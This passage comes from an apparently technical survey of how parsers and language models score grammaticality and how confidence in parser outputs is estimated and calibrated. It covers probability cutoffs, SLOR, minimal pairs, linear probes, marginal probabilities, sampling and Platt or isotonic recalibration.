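The Stanford Parser contributed very little to this. Removing its features lowered the correlation on development data from 0.668 to 0.662. Removing the Link Grammar Parser lowered it to 0.632, even though that parser only indicated whether it could find a complete analysis. Link Grammar is a hand-written grammar designed to analyse only grammatical sentences, whereas grammars learned from treebanks usually produce some tree for any input. A failure to parse with Link Grammar is therefore informative, but used alone, the Link Grammar result was no more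 accurate than always giving the more common label.

Heilman and colleagues also tested an older system that relied heavily on fragments of parse trees. It had been very good at telling news sentences from text generated by a language model, but its predictions for the learners' sentences correlated at only 0.321 with the ratings. High accuracy on artificial errors evidently does not reliably predict accuracy on real ones.

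### Why no cutoff on probability can work

Unlike a conditional parser, a language model assigns a probability to the sentence itself. But *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) warns against reading this probability, $P(x)$, as a degree of grammaticality. $P(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence is exactly $x$, which is tiny for almost any sentence. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally grammatical, but the first is more probable because people write about cats much more often. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable, for the same reason that longer translations are.

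No fixed probability cutoff can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all sentences sum to one, so at most $1/\varepsilon$ sentences can have a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more. With a cutoff of 0.01, a language could have at most 100 grammatical sentences. A lower cutoff allows more, but always a finite number, and English has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one.

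Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a probability cutoff can't separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Language models give every string some probability, even the ungrammatical ones. Suppose that "The moon emerge" has a probability of one in a billion. At most a billion strings can have that probability or higher, and there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than "The moon emerge". A cutoff high enough to reject that string would reject them too.

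The argument applies only to raw probability, and it depends on sentences having no maximum length. It doesn't rule out a cutoff on the average log-probability per word, because infinitely many sentences can have a high average. It also doesn't settle whether probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of the same length. Chomsky predicted in 1957 that if word sequences of a given length were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. One possible reason is that a sentence's probability also depends on things other than grammaticality.

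### How the message affects a sentence's probability

Hu and colleagues treat writing a sentence as two events: a writer has a message $m$ to express, and then expresses it either correctly ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$). The probability of the string $x$ is then

$$P(x) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(x \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The last factor is how likely anyone is to want to express that message, which has nothing to do with grammar.

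One example combines *the* or *a* with *moon* or *moons* and *emerge* or *emerges*. Of the eight strings this produces, only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. Because Earth has only one moon, people seldom write about several, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

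For example, suppose that the message about one moon has a probability of one in a million, the message about several moons has a probability of one in ten billion, and people leave the *s* off the verb one time in a thousand. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about one in a billion, ten times that of "The moons emerge". But it is a thousand times less probable than "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message.

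To generalize this, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, and that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. (If two wordings are both correct, as in "gave presents to the children" and "gave the children presents", they count the choice of wording as part of the message.) For a grammatical sentence $x$ and a version $x'$ with a single error, they derive

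$$\ln P(x) \approx \ln P(m), \qquad \ln P(x') \approx \ln P(m) + \ln \varepsilon + c,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error and $c$ is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\ln P(m)$ and leaves only the cost of the error. With two unrelated sentences the messages differ, nothing cancels, and the difference between the messages can easily outweigh the error.

Hu and colleagues tested their theory's predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two language models for each language. If the message affects a sentence's probability as much as they propose, then when a grammatical sentence has a high probability, its ungrammatical partner should too. The log-probabilities were strongly correlated within pairs, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. Differences in log-probability also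 correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences. In English, this relationship was weaker for pairs whose meanings were less alike, as predicted, but the much smaller Chinese set showed no clear sign of this.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

If length and rare words distort the score, one can try to remove their effects. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein proposed in 2012:

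$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{\ln P(x) - \ln P_u(x)}{|x|}.$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of words and $P_u(x)$ is the product of the words' individual frequencies. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much more probable each word is in its context than on its own, averaged over the words.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) illustrates the correction with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Suppose a model gives these sentences log-probabilities of −18 and −25. Dividing by six words gives −3.0 and −4.2, so the second sentence still scores lower because it contains a rarer name. If the logarithms of the products of their word frequencies are −36 and −43, subtracting these before dividing by six gives both sentences a SLOR of 3.0.

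Lau and colleagues tested how well such scores predict people's ratings. They machine-translated sentences into another language and back to introduce many kinds of flaw, then asked crowd workers to rate the results. They also used 133 short examples from a linguistics textbook. The table shows the correlation between the average rating and three scores from a recurrent neural network, a type of language model common at the time. The last column gives two estimates of how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's.

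| Test sentences | Log-probability | Log-probability per word | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Textbook examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73–0.78 |

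SLOR improved the predictions for all the translated sentences, and in German it came fairly close to the level of a single person. On the textbook examples, both corrections made the network's predictions worse. Those examples are under ten words long, so length is less of a problem, and they often go wrong at a single word, so an average can hide the error. A much simpler model that looked at only one preceding word did best on them. It scored each sentence by its least probable word, adjusted for that word's frequency. It reached 0.45 when trained on the British National Corpus, which the network in the table was also trained on for this test, and 0.51 when trained on English Wikipedia.

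The Stanford Parser also did badly here, with correlations of at most 0.26 on the British National Corpus sentences. Lau and colleagues point out that it was trained on a different kind of text, and that its scores are arbitrary values for ranking trees rather than true probabilities, so they draw no conclusion about grammars in general.

Kann and colleagues found a smaller benefit from SLOR when they used it to rate 2,955 sentences that computer programs had shortened. SLOR's correlation with human fluency ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for log-probability per word. It also did slightly better than a standard measure that, unlike SLOR, relies on comparing each sentence with several human-written versions.

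SLOR can't correct for an unlikely message made of ordinary words. "The pizza ate the anchovies" contains the same words as "The anchovies ate the pizza", so its length and frequency corrections are identical, and any difference in SLOR comes from the model's expectations about who eats whom. (Neither is very likely.)

Hu and colleagues tested whether any such correction produces a workable cutoff. They pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections, ignoring which sentences belonged together, and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They used raw log-probability, SLOR and three other corrected scores. The AUROC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75. SLOR and log-probability per word did best, but even with these, the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped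 heavily.

Hu and colleagues call this overlap counterintuitive, because language models almost always write grammatical sentences. The two facts are compatible because how often a model writes grammatical sentences depends on their total probability, while a cutoff applies to the probability of each string. If grammatical strings have 99% of the total probability, spread over an enormous number of sentences, the model will rarely write an ungrammatical one, even though many grammatical sentences are less probable than "The moon emerge".

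### Minimal pairs and their critics

Researchers usually test language models on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and mean nearly the same thing, because comparing two versions of the same message cancels out the message's probability. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. In the English collections that Hu and colleagues used, the models passed on about 80% of pairs.

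Like the AUROC, this figure measures how often a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, but the AUROC also compares sentences from different pairs. The models still ranked about a fifth of the pairs wrongly, so controlling for the message doesn't remove every source of error. Some published pairs are also badly matched. One set from linguistics papers pairs a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". If a model scores the ungrammatical sentence higher in such a pair, that may be only because its message is likelier.

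Leivada, Dentella and Günther objected to the whole method in 2024. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, they argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another, so a model that needs a comparison has an "inherent discrepancy from humans". They say that if probability reflected grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also consider it unfair to compare people's judgments of single sentences with models' scores on pairs.

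Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the missing threshold, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, because the model's probabilities must also reflect that people talk about one moon more often than several. They argue that a fair test should suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. In their view, asking a language model directly whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't solve the problem, because the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means.

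The reply convincingly defends minimal pairs as a research method. Poor separation in the pooled data doesn't show that a model hasn't learned grammar. But Leivada and colleagues are right that someone who has only one sentence can't use the score to find out whether it is grammatical. A program could generate near neighbours of the sentence and compare their probabilities, but it would need a way to identify which neighbours express the same message. Otherwise, it might "correct" the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" to "The moon emerges".

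### Reading grammaticality from inside the model

A language model may encode more about a sentence than the sentence's probability shows. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before it computes the probability of the next token. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) looks for grammaticality in these vectors in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

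They took the last layer's vector for the final punctuation mark of each sentence and fitted a very simple classifier, known as a probe. Let $\mu_1$ be the average vector of the grammatical training sentences and $\mu_0$ that of the ungrammatical ones. After centring the vectors, the probe computes

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and classifies a new sentence with vector $v$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot v > 0$. Unlike a minimal-pair test, this judges one sentence at a time, with the same cutoff for every sentence.

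Li and Kim first fitted probes on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 sets of English sentences, each targeting a particular kind of error. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. By that fairly lenient standard, the smallest model's probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets and the best model's on 94.0%, and larger models generally did better.

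Judging single sentences was still less accurate than comparing probabilities within minimal pairs. When the probe could also compare the two sentences of a pair, its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of probability to 6.9 points above, and it tended to do better than probability in larger models. Some kinds of error were easier to detect from the vectors in nearly every model, and others from the probabilities. Li and Kim conclude that some grammatical information in the vectors may never reach the output probabilities, so a test based only on probability can underestimate what a model encodes.

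The probe might have learned only to detect improbable sentences. To check, Li and Kim fitted new probes on ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the available sentences and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth, reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. A probe that had learned only to detect probability should have failed on ordinary test sentences. Instead, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model and rose by as much as 6.1 in others. Training on sentences that strengthened the usual relationship changed accuracy by only −2.6 to +1.5 points.

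This is good evidence that the probes found something other than probability. But the experiment changed only the training sentences, not the test sentences, so it doesn't measure how well a probe handles the hardest cases, such as rare but grammatical sentences.

The probes also did not depend on a narrow set of errors. Li and Kim fitted probes on one kind of error and tested them on others, and leaving out tests on the same kind lowered the success rate by only about two points. The signal appeared at the word that made a sentence ungrammatical but not at the word before it. Probes fitted on English also worked to some extent in French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. Performance fell little in these languages for the Llama models but a lot for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

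Accuracy was only about one point lower on average for sentences that described implausible events. Grammar probes succeeded in 55.9% of tests on grammar, but in only 11.2% of tests on other properties of sentences, such as whether they were true or described a possible event. When Li and Kim removed from $\theta$ the part it shared with those other properties, the probes worked about as well as before. When they removed the part it shared with other grammar probes, the probes performed at chance.

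For a user checking a single sentence, the main limitation is accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful English probes were right 66.6% of the time on average, in a test where guessing would score 50%. Li and Kim deliberately kept their probe simple and didn't look for the best layer. They report that Wang and colleagues (2026) got higher accuracy from a more flexible probe trained to distinguish sentences in ordinary text from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled.

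The probe can also output a number between 0 and 1, but that number depends on the scale of the model's vectors, so its size is as arbitrary as that of a perceptron's score.

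## Confidence in single parts of an output

A program that extracts who ate what from a sentence relies on one or two arcs, and none of the scores described so far measures confidence in a single arc well. The probability of the whole tree drops when any part of the sentence is doubtful, even one the program never uses. The score of the step that draws an arc can be close to 1 even if the parser made the doubtful choice several steps earlier.

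Most methods for scoring a single part compare the predicted output with other outputs for the same input and check how often the part appears in them. In parsing, for example, an arc that makes *pizza* depend on *ate* scores high if every plausible tree contains it, while an arc that makes *with* depend on *pizza* scores lower if only half of them do. The methods differ in which alternative outputs they consider and how much weight they give each one.

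### Three ways to choose the rivals

*Are You Sure?* (Mejer and Crammer, 2012) compares three such methods on MSTParser, a graph-based parser whose scores are sums of learned weights, not probabilities.

The first method uses a single rival. To score an arc $e$ in the best tree $\hat{t}$, it searches for the best tree that does not contain $e$ and takes the difference:

$$\text{margin}(e) = \text{Score}(\hat{t}) - \max_{t:\, e \notin t} \text{Score}(t).$$

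A large margin means that the best tree without the arc scores much lower than the best tree with it. The margin has no upper limit, so it can rank arcs but can't serve as a probability.

The second method lists the $k$ best trees and calculates the share that contain the arc, weighting each tree by its score. Mejer and Crammer used 10 to 20 trees for most languages.

The third method adds random noise to all the parser's learned weights and finds the best tree under the new weights. It does this 50 times, and an arc that appears in 40 of the 50 trees gets a confidence of 0.8. The method works with any parser that scores trees with learned weights, including one trained with the perceptron.

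The sentence "Book that flight" shows how the first two differ. Its three best trees score 26, 25 and 24. In the best tree, *flight* depends on *Book* and *that* depends on *flight*. In the second, *that* depends on *Book* and *flight* depends on *that*. In the third, *that* and *flight* both depend on *Book*. The last column of the table gives the marginal probability, which uses all nine possible trees and is explained below.

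| Arc in the best tree | Margin | Weighted share of the three best trees | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| root → Book | more than 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Book → flight | 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| flight → that | 1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The margin is the same for the last two arcs, because the second-best tree lacks both of them. It doesn't depend on the third tree, which contains one but not the other. The weighted share does use the third tree, but scores of 26, 25 and 24 give the trees almost equal weight. The share also depends heavily on $k$. With only the two best trees, both arcs would have a share of 0.51.

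The second method works less well on long sentences. If ten words in a sentence each have two plausible heads, and the choices are independent, the sentence has 1,024 plausible trees. A list of the best 20 covers only a few of these, and most of them are nearly identical. In a longer report, *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction*, Mejer and Crammer (2011) cite this similarity as a basic way the $k$ best outputs differ from those produced with perturbed weights.

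### How well they find wrong arcs

Mejer and Crammer trained the parser on 14 languages, where it found the right head for 77% to 93% of words. They then ranked all the arcs in each test set from least to most confident, hoping the wrong ones would come first. Their main measure was average precision. They calculated it by finding, at each wrong arc, the share of arcs up to and including that one that were wrong, then averaging these shares. If the only wrong arcs are in places 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. A random order scores about the same as the parser's error rate.

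| Averages over 14 languages | Perturbed weights | Margin | Weighted $k$ best | Perturbed weights, ties broken by margin | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.535 | 0.518 | 0.304 | 0.547 | 0.147 |
| Precision after finding 10% of wrong arcs | 0.729 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.724 | 0.145 |
| Precision after finding 90% of wrong arcs | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.157 | 0.348 | 0.147 |

Perturbation was best at finding the first errors, but the margin was better at finding the last ones. With 50 trees, 70% to 80% of the arcs had one of the top three confidence values, and perturbation can't rank arcs that share a value. Using the margin to break ties fixed most of this problem.

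On English, this combined method found 46% of the wrong arcs in the least confident 10% of all arcs. Of the 550 least confident arcs, 412 were wrong. Checking arcs in this order would save an annotator a lot of work, but the other 90% of arcs still contained more than half of the errors, and about one in 15 of those arcs was wrong. Even a perfect ranking couldn't have put all the errors in the first 10%, because 11% of the arcs were wrong.

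The same approach worked better for finding names in English text, where only 3.3% of words had a wrong label. Mejer and Crammer found 70% of these errors by inspecting 5% of the words, and 86% by inspecting 10%.

Mejer and Crammer also checked whether the confidences matched the frequency of correct arcs. The perturbation method's confidences were close in five languages, too low in seven and too high in two. This mixed result is unsurprising, because the confidences depend on how much noise the method adds. With almost no noise, all 50 trees are identical and every arc gets a confidence of 1.0, while a lot of noise makes the trees nearly random. Mejer and Crammer chose the amount of noise that gave the best ranking of errors on separate sentences, so a confidence of 0.8 did not have to mean that 80% of such arcs were correct.

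Mejer and Crammer calculated that about 3,400 sampled trees would guarantee, with 95% probability, that the estimates for all of 500,000 words were within 0.05 of the values that endless sampling would give. But for ranking errors, performance stopped improving at about 30 trees, and even two per sentence were much better than a random order.

### Marginal probabilities

If a model assigns a probability to every tree, there is no need to choose a few rivals. The marginal probability of an arc is the total probability of all trees that contain it:

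$$p(e \mid x) = \sum_{t:\, e \in t} p(t \mid x).$$

The three best trees for "Book that flight" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first and third contain the arc from *Book* to *flight*, so its marginal probability is 0.76. Only the first contains the arc from *flight* to *that*, so its marginal probability is 0.67.

Many graph-based parsers compute a simpler number by applying softmax to the scores of one word's possible heads. This number differs from a marginal probability because it ignores the requirement that the arcs form a tree. *Maximum Spanning Trees Are Invariant to Temperature Scaling in Graph-based Dependency Parsing* (Grünewald, 2021) gives a full set of these numbers for "Mary likes fluffy cats". The next table compares them with the marginal probabilities they imply when exactly one word depends on the root.

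| Word | Head | Softmax over heads | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | likes | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| likes | root | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| fluffy | cats | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| cats | likes | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Softmax assigns a probability of 0.12 to *cats* depending on *fluffy*. But *fluffy* probably depends on *cats*, and two words can't each be the head of the other. Ruling out such loops leaves fewer alternatives to the arc from *likes* to *cats*, so that arc's probability rises from 0.74 to 0.86. Only a comparison with annotated trees can show whether 0.86 is more accurate.

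A 20-word sentence has about $5 \times 10^{24}$ possible trees, too many to add up their probabilities one at a time. The matrix-tree theorem makes this unnecessary, because the arc weights can be arranged in a matrix whose determinant equals the total weight of all trees. *Unbiased and Efficient Sampling of Dependency Trees* (Stanojević, 2022) describes a version that Koo and colleagues published in 2007 for trees with a single arc from the root. It gives the exact marginal probability of every arc, in time proportional to the cube of the sentence length.

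Stanojević also shows that a program can go wrong if it uses an arc's weight instead of its marginal probability. In his example, a sentence has three equally probable trees. Word A depends on the root in two of them, and word C in the third. The marginal probabilities of these root arcs are 2/3 and 1/3, but their weights are equal. An earlier method for drawing random trees chose the root arc by weight, so it drew the third tree half the time instead of a third of the time.

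Parsers still use these exact calculations. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, built a neural parser that assigns a probability to every possible tree and updates these probabilities after each word. In "The old man the boat", most readers take *man* for a noun until the second *the* shows that it is a verb. The size of the parser's update was a better predictor of how much such sentences slow readers down than the improbability of the next word. The study tested the parser as a model of human readers, so its marginal probabilities might still be poorly calibrated.

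An exact calculation also can't correct scores that are on the wrong scale. Doubling every arc score for "Book that flight" would raise the marginal probability of the arc from *flight* to *that* from 0.67 to 0.87. The best tree would stay the same, as Grünewald proves for any sentence and any positive multiplier, so you can't tell from a parser's accuracy whether the scale is right. Mejer and Crammer tried marginal probabilities with models that were not trained to produce probabilities, and had to tune the scale themselves. In parsing, the resulting probabilities ranked errors less well than the margin did.

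### Tags and phrases

For a sequence of tags, the forward-backward algorithm gives exact marginal probabilities. It applies to models in which each tag's score depends only on the sentence and the neighbouring tags. Let $\alpha_i(t)$ be the total weight of all ways to tag the first $i$ words that end with tag $t$, and $\beta_i(t)$ the total weight of all ways to continue from there to the end of the sentence. If $Z$ is the total weight of all complete tag sequences, then

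$$p(y_i = t \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_i(t)\,\beta_i(t)}{Z}.$$

The algorithm calculates each $\alpha$ from the $\alpha$ values for the previous word, and each $\beta$ from the $\beta$ values for the next word. With 47 tags, a 20-word sentence has almost $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible tag sequences, but each of the two passes takes only about 44,000 small steps.

Nguyen and O'Connor used this algorithm to compare two kinds of tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles. A hidden Markov model estimates how likely tags and words are to occur together, while a conditional random field estimates the probability of the tags given the words. To make the comparison fair, they trained the conditional random field on less data, so that both models tagged about 88.7% of words correctly. The hidden Markov model was underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.0153, while the conditional random field was overconfident,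 with a smaller error of 0.0081. The conditional random field was also significantly better calibrated for most individual tags, though the hidden Markov model did better on 29 of the 100 most common pairs of neighbouring tags.

These errors look tiny partly because Nguyen and O'Connor included the probability of all 47 tags for every word, and only one of the 47 is right. Most of the predictions were therefore easy, such as a probability near zero that *the* is a verb. A user who wants to know how far to trust the tags the system chose needs a separate check on those tags alone.

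For trees made of nested phrases, a similar method called inside-outside adds up the probabilities of all trees that contain a given phrase. Sánchez-Sáez, Sánchez and Benedí (2009), in *Statistical Confidence Measures for Probabilistic Parsing*, used it to mark each phrase and word class in a parse as right or wrong. With their most detailed grammar, accepting all of these would misjudge the 16.4% that were wrong. Rejecting those with a low marginal probability reduced the share misjudged to 14.0%. With a simpler grammar that made more errors, the share fell more, from 17.8% to 12.3%.

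### Sampling from a transition-based parser

In a transition-based parser, a step's probability can depend on the whole history of actions, so there is usually no efficient way to add up the probabilities of all the trees. Keith and colleagues estimated marginal probabilities by sampling instead. At each step, their parser chooses an action at random according to the step probabilities, as Goldberg's parser did during training. Each run produces a complete tree and takes about as long as greedy parsing. The share of sampled trees that contain an arc is an estimate of its marginal probability.

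Their example is a sentence in which a woman sees a man with a telescope. In 100 sampled trees, *telescope* depended on *saw* 72 times, meaning she used the telescope, and on *man* 28 times, meaning he had it. A greedy parser returns only the first reading, with no sign that there is a second. The counts give estimated probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28, but another 100 trees could easily give 0.68 and 0.32.

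Sampling also captures uncertainty from steps before the one that draws the arc. At step 7 of the anchovies sentence, a sampling parser would choose RIGHTARC instead of SHIFT about 40% of the time. The arc from *pizza* to *with* would therefore appear in fewer than 60 of 100 sampled trees, even though the step that draws it looks almost certain. The share of sampled trees that contain an arc doesn't depend on which analyses survived pruning, unlike the entity confidences that spaCy takes from a beam.

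Keith and colleagues sampled 100 trees for each of 2,002 English sentences and compared the arcs, including their grammatical labels, with the gold standard. The greedy parser got 80.8% of arcs right. Of the arcs that appeared in all 100 sampled trees, 96.9% were right, but they included only 31.7% of the gold arcs. The arcs that appeared in at least one tree included 93.6% of the gold arcs, along with many wrong ones.

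The shares were also reasonably well calibrated, given that nobody had adjusted them. They were slightly too high, especially in the middle of the range, where arcs with an average share of about 60% were right 52.8% of the time.

Many programs need a chain of several arcs, for example to connect a killer to a victim. Keith and colleagues measured the share of sampled trees that contained the whole chain, which accounts for arcs that tend to be right or wrong together. Longer chains were less well calibrated than single arcs, but the shares were still useful for choosing which chains to accept. For chains of three arcs, the greedy parser scored 50.6% on F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted chains that are right) with the share of gold chains found. Accepting only chains that appeared in at least 95% of the trees gave a precision of 90.1% but found only 11.6% of the gold chains.

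Alternative parses that appear rarely can matter too. Keith and colleagues searched news articles for people killed by police, using a rule that looked for certain arcs between words such as *police*, *shot* and the victim's name. For several real victims, the rule matched only one sentence, and in only one of that sentence's 100 parse trees. A journalist who wants a complete list may accept many false alarms to find these names.

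Samples are less useful for choosing a whole tree. The most frequent tree had 80.7% of its arcs right, slightly below the greedy parser's 80.8%, and it was slightly worse for chains of every length. Keith and colleagues suggest that 100 samples may be too few, or that label bias may give some bad trees a high probability. For some sentences, 100 samples are clearly too few. The samples for "The sheikh in wheel - chair has been attacked with a F - 16 - launched bomb" included 98 different trees, and the most frequent one appeared twice. Different trees can agree on many individual arcs, however, and choosing the most frequent head and label for each word raised accuracy to 81.4%, although the chosen arcs don't always form a tree.

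### Sampling which names belong together

Some parts of an output are hard to score without samples. In coreference resolution, a system groups the phrases in a document that refer to the same person or thing. The system that Nguyen and O'Connor tested links each phrase to an earlier one or starts a new group. Two phrases can end up in the same group through a chain of links, so the probability of a direct link between them doesn't measure how likely they are to be in the same group.

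They drew 1,000 random groupings of each document and counted how often each pair of phrases fell in the same group. Across 4.3 million pairs, the calibration error was 0.0087, with slight overconfidence for middle and high values. As with the tags, the pool includes every pair in a document, and most pairs in a long document are probably unrelated.

The samples helped trace errors in a larger system that counted news reports of attacks by each country. An article from 1990 quoted fears that "Mr. Hussein might attack Saudi Arabia". The system counted this as an attack by Iraq only when it grouped "Mr. Hussein" with "President Saddam Hussein of Iraq", which it did in half of the samples. In others, it grouped some mentions of Hussein with President Bush, presumably because both were called "President". A single best grouping would not have shown this variation.

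### Results from newer systems

More recent systems often rank their outputs well but still report confidences that are much too high. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) tested three versions of GLiNER, a neural model that finds names and gives each one a confidence. The AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, so the confidences distinguished right names from wrong ones fairly well. But the calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.47, which is too large for the confidences to be used as probabilities without correction.

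In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with sampling. They trained a small language model to list the names in company filings, then tested it on filings, financial news and tweets. The table shows how well three kinds of confidence separated correct names from wrong ones. The first is an average over all the tokens in the output, and the second covers only the tokens of the name. The third is the share of five randomly generated outputs that contained the name.

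| Confidence based on | AUROC, filings | AUROC, news | AUROC, tweets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Tokens of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Share of five outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.10–0.12 |

The score for the whole output was best on filings but fell furthest on unfamiliar text. Zheng and colleagues think this is because most of the tokens are brackets, quotation marks and other parts of the required format. The model gives these a probability near 1 on any text, which masks its uncertainty about the names.

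The share of the five outputs containing a name was much better calibrated than the other two scores, but it ranked names less well than their own token probabilities did. With five outputs, the share can take only a few values, so many names tie. On news and tweets, accuracy also dropped among the names with the highest shares, which users would rely on most, because the model repeated the same mistakes in every output.

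Comparing the top candidates from a beam has had mixed results. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) tested this on six parsers that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. They measured how similar the candidates were and treated disagreement as a sign of error. This gives one score for the whole graph, but the reasoning is the same as for single parts. The best parser averaged only 0.265 on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding graphs at random and 1 is as good as knowing each graph's true quality.

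More candidates usually made the scores worse. With ten candidates, one parser's result fell below zero, meaning that discarding its graphs at random would have worked better than using the scores to choose which to discard. Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger beams bring in more varied candidates, whose disagreement is a weaker sign of the best one's quality. Mejer and Crammer similarly found that their lists of the $k$ best outputs became much less useful when $k$ was too large.

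### Errors that every rival shares

All of these methods measure how much the model's alternatives differ, so they can't detect a mistake that appears in every alternative. In Keith and colleagues' test, 3.1% of the arcs that appeared in all 100 trees were wrong. That is about one wrong arc for every 100 words of text, each with an estimated probability of 1.0. Drawing more trees would lower some of these estimates slightly, but it wouldn't help where the model gives the correct arc almost no probability.

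Sometimes the model can't produce the right answer at all. Sánchez-Sáez and colleagues give an example in which a grammar allows four trees for a sentence, none of them correct. The marginal probabilities are still summed correctly over the four trees. The wrong label appears in only one tree, and its low probability of 0.25 makes the error detectable. If all four trees had contained the wrong label, its probability would have been 1.

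Differences in annotation conventions cause the same problem. In Keith and colleagues' test, 6.4% of the gold arcs appeared in none of the 100 trees, often because the parser and the treebank followed different rules. For instance, the treebank labelled arcs between the words of a person's name "name", while the parser had learned to label them "compound". These arcs alone made up 0.7% of the gold standard. Pommeret and colleagues found that one such clash, over adverbs of place, accounted for 7 of their Latin parser's 37 main errors. A parser that has learned one convention thoroughly will follow it in every sample. Training several parsers independently wouldn't reveal the clash either if they all learned from the same treebank.

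Marginal probabilities can help developers find such errors once they have gold trees to compare against. If the gold arc has a probability of 0.4, the parser nearly got it right, and the mistake may be isolated. If the gold arc never appears in 100 samples, the developer should check whether the parser has learned a different rule.

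## Fitting a map from scores to the chance of being correct

Badly inflated confidence scores are sometimes easy to correct. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to write queries for the Spider database questions. The model's own probabilities had a calibration error of 0.416, which a formula with two adjustable numbers cut to 0.044.

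Recalibration means choosing those numbers so that the resulting probabilities match how often outputs are right in a set that someone has marked right or wrong. The marked outputs have to come from examples the system did not learn from. A system is usually more accurate on its training examples, so a map fitted to those would overstate the chance of being correct.

### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

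Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for support vector machines, turns a confidence $s$ into log-odds, applies a straight line, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(w_0 + w_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $w_1$ stretches or compresses the confidences, and $w_0$ shifts them all up or down. We choose the pair that makes the observed marks most probable. If the score is not between 0 and 1, as with a parser's linear scores, it can replace the log-odds.

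Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, the temperature $\tau$. Liu and colleagues point out that, for yes-or-no events, it is Platt scaling with $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1/\tau$. For a choice among many tokens, it divides each token's linear score by $\tau$ before the softmax.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It looks for the values $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - \theta(s_i)\bigr)^2,$$

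where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and a higher score may never get a lower value. The result is a staircase.

The table fits all three to the made-up parser from earlier, which gave 100 trees confidences of 0.99, 0.95 or 0.90.

| Raw confidence | Trees | Correct | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
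| 0.90 | 20 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

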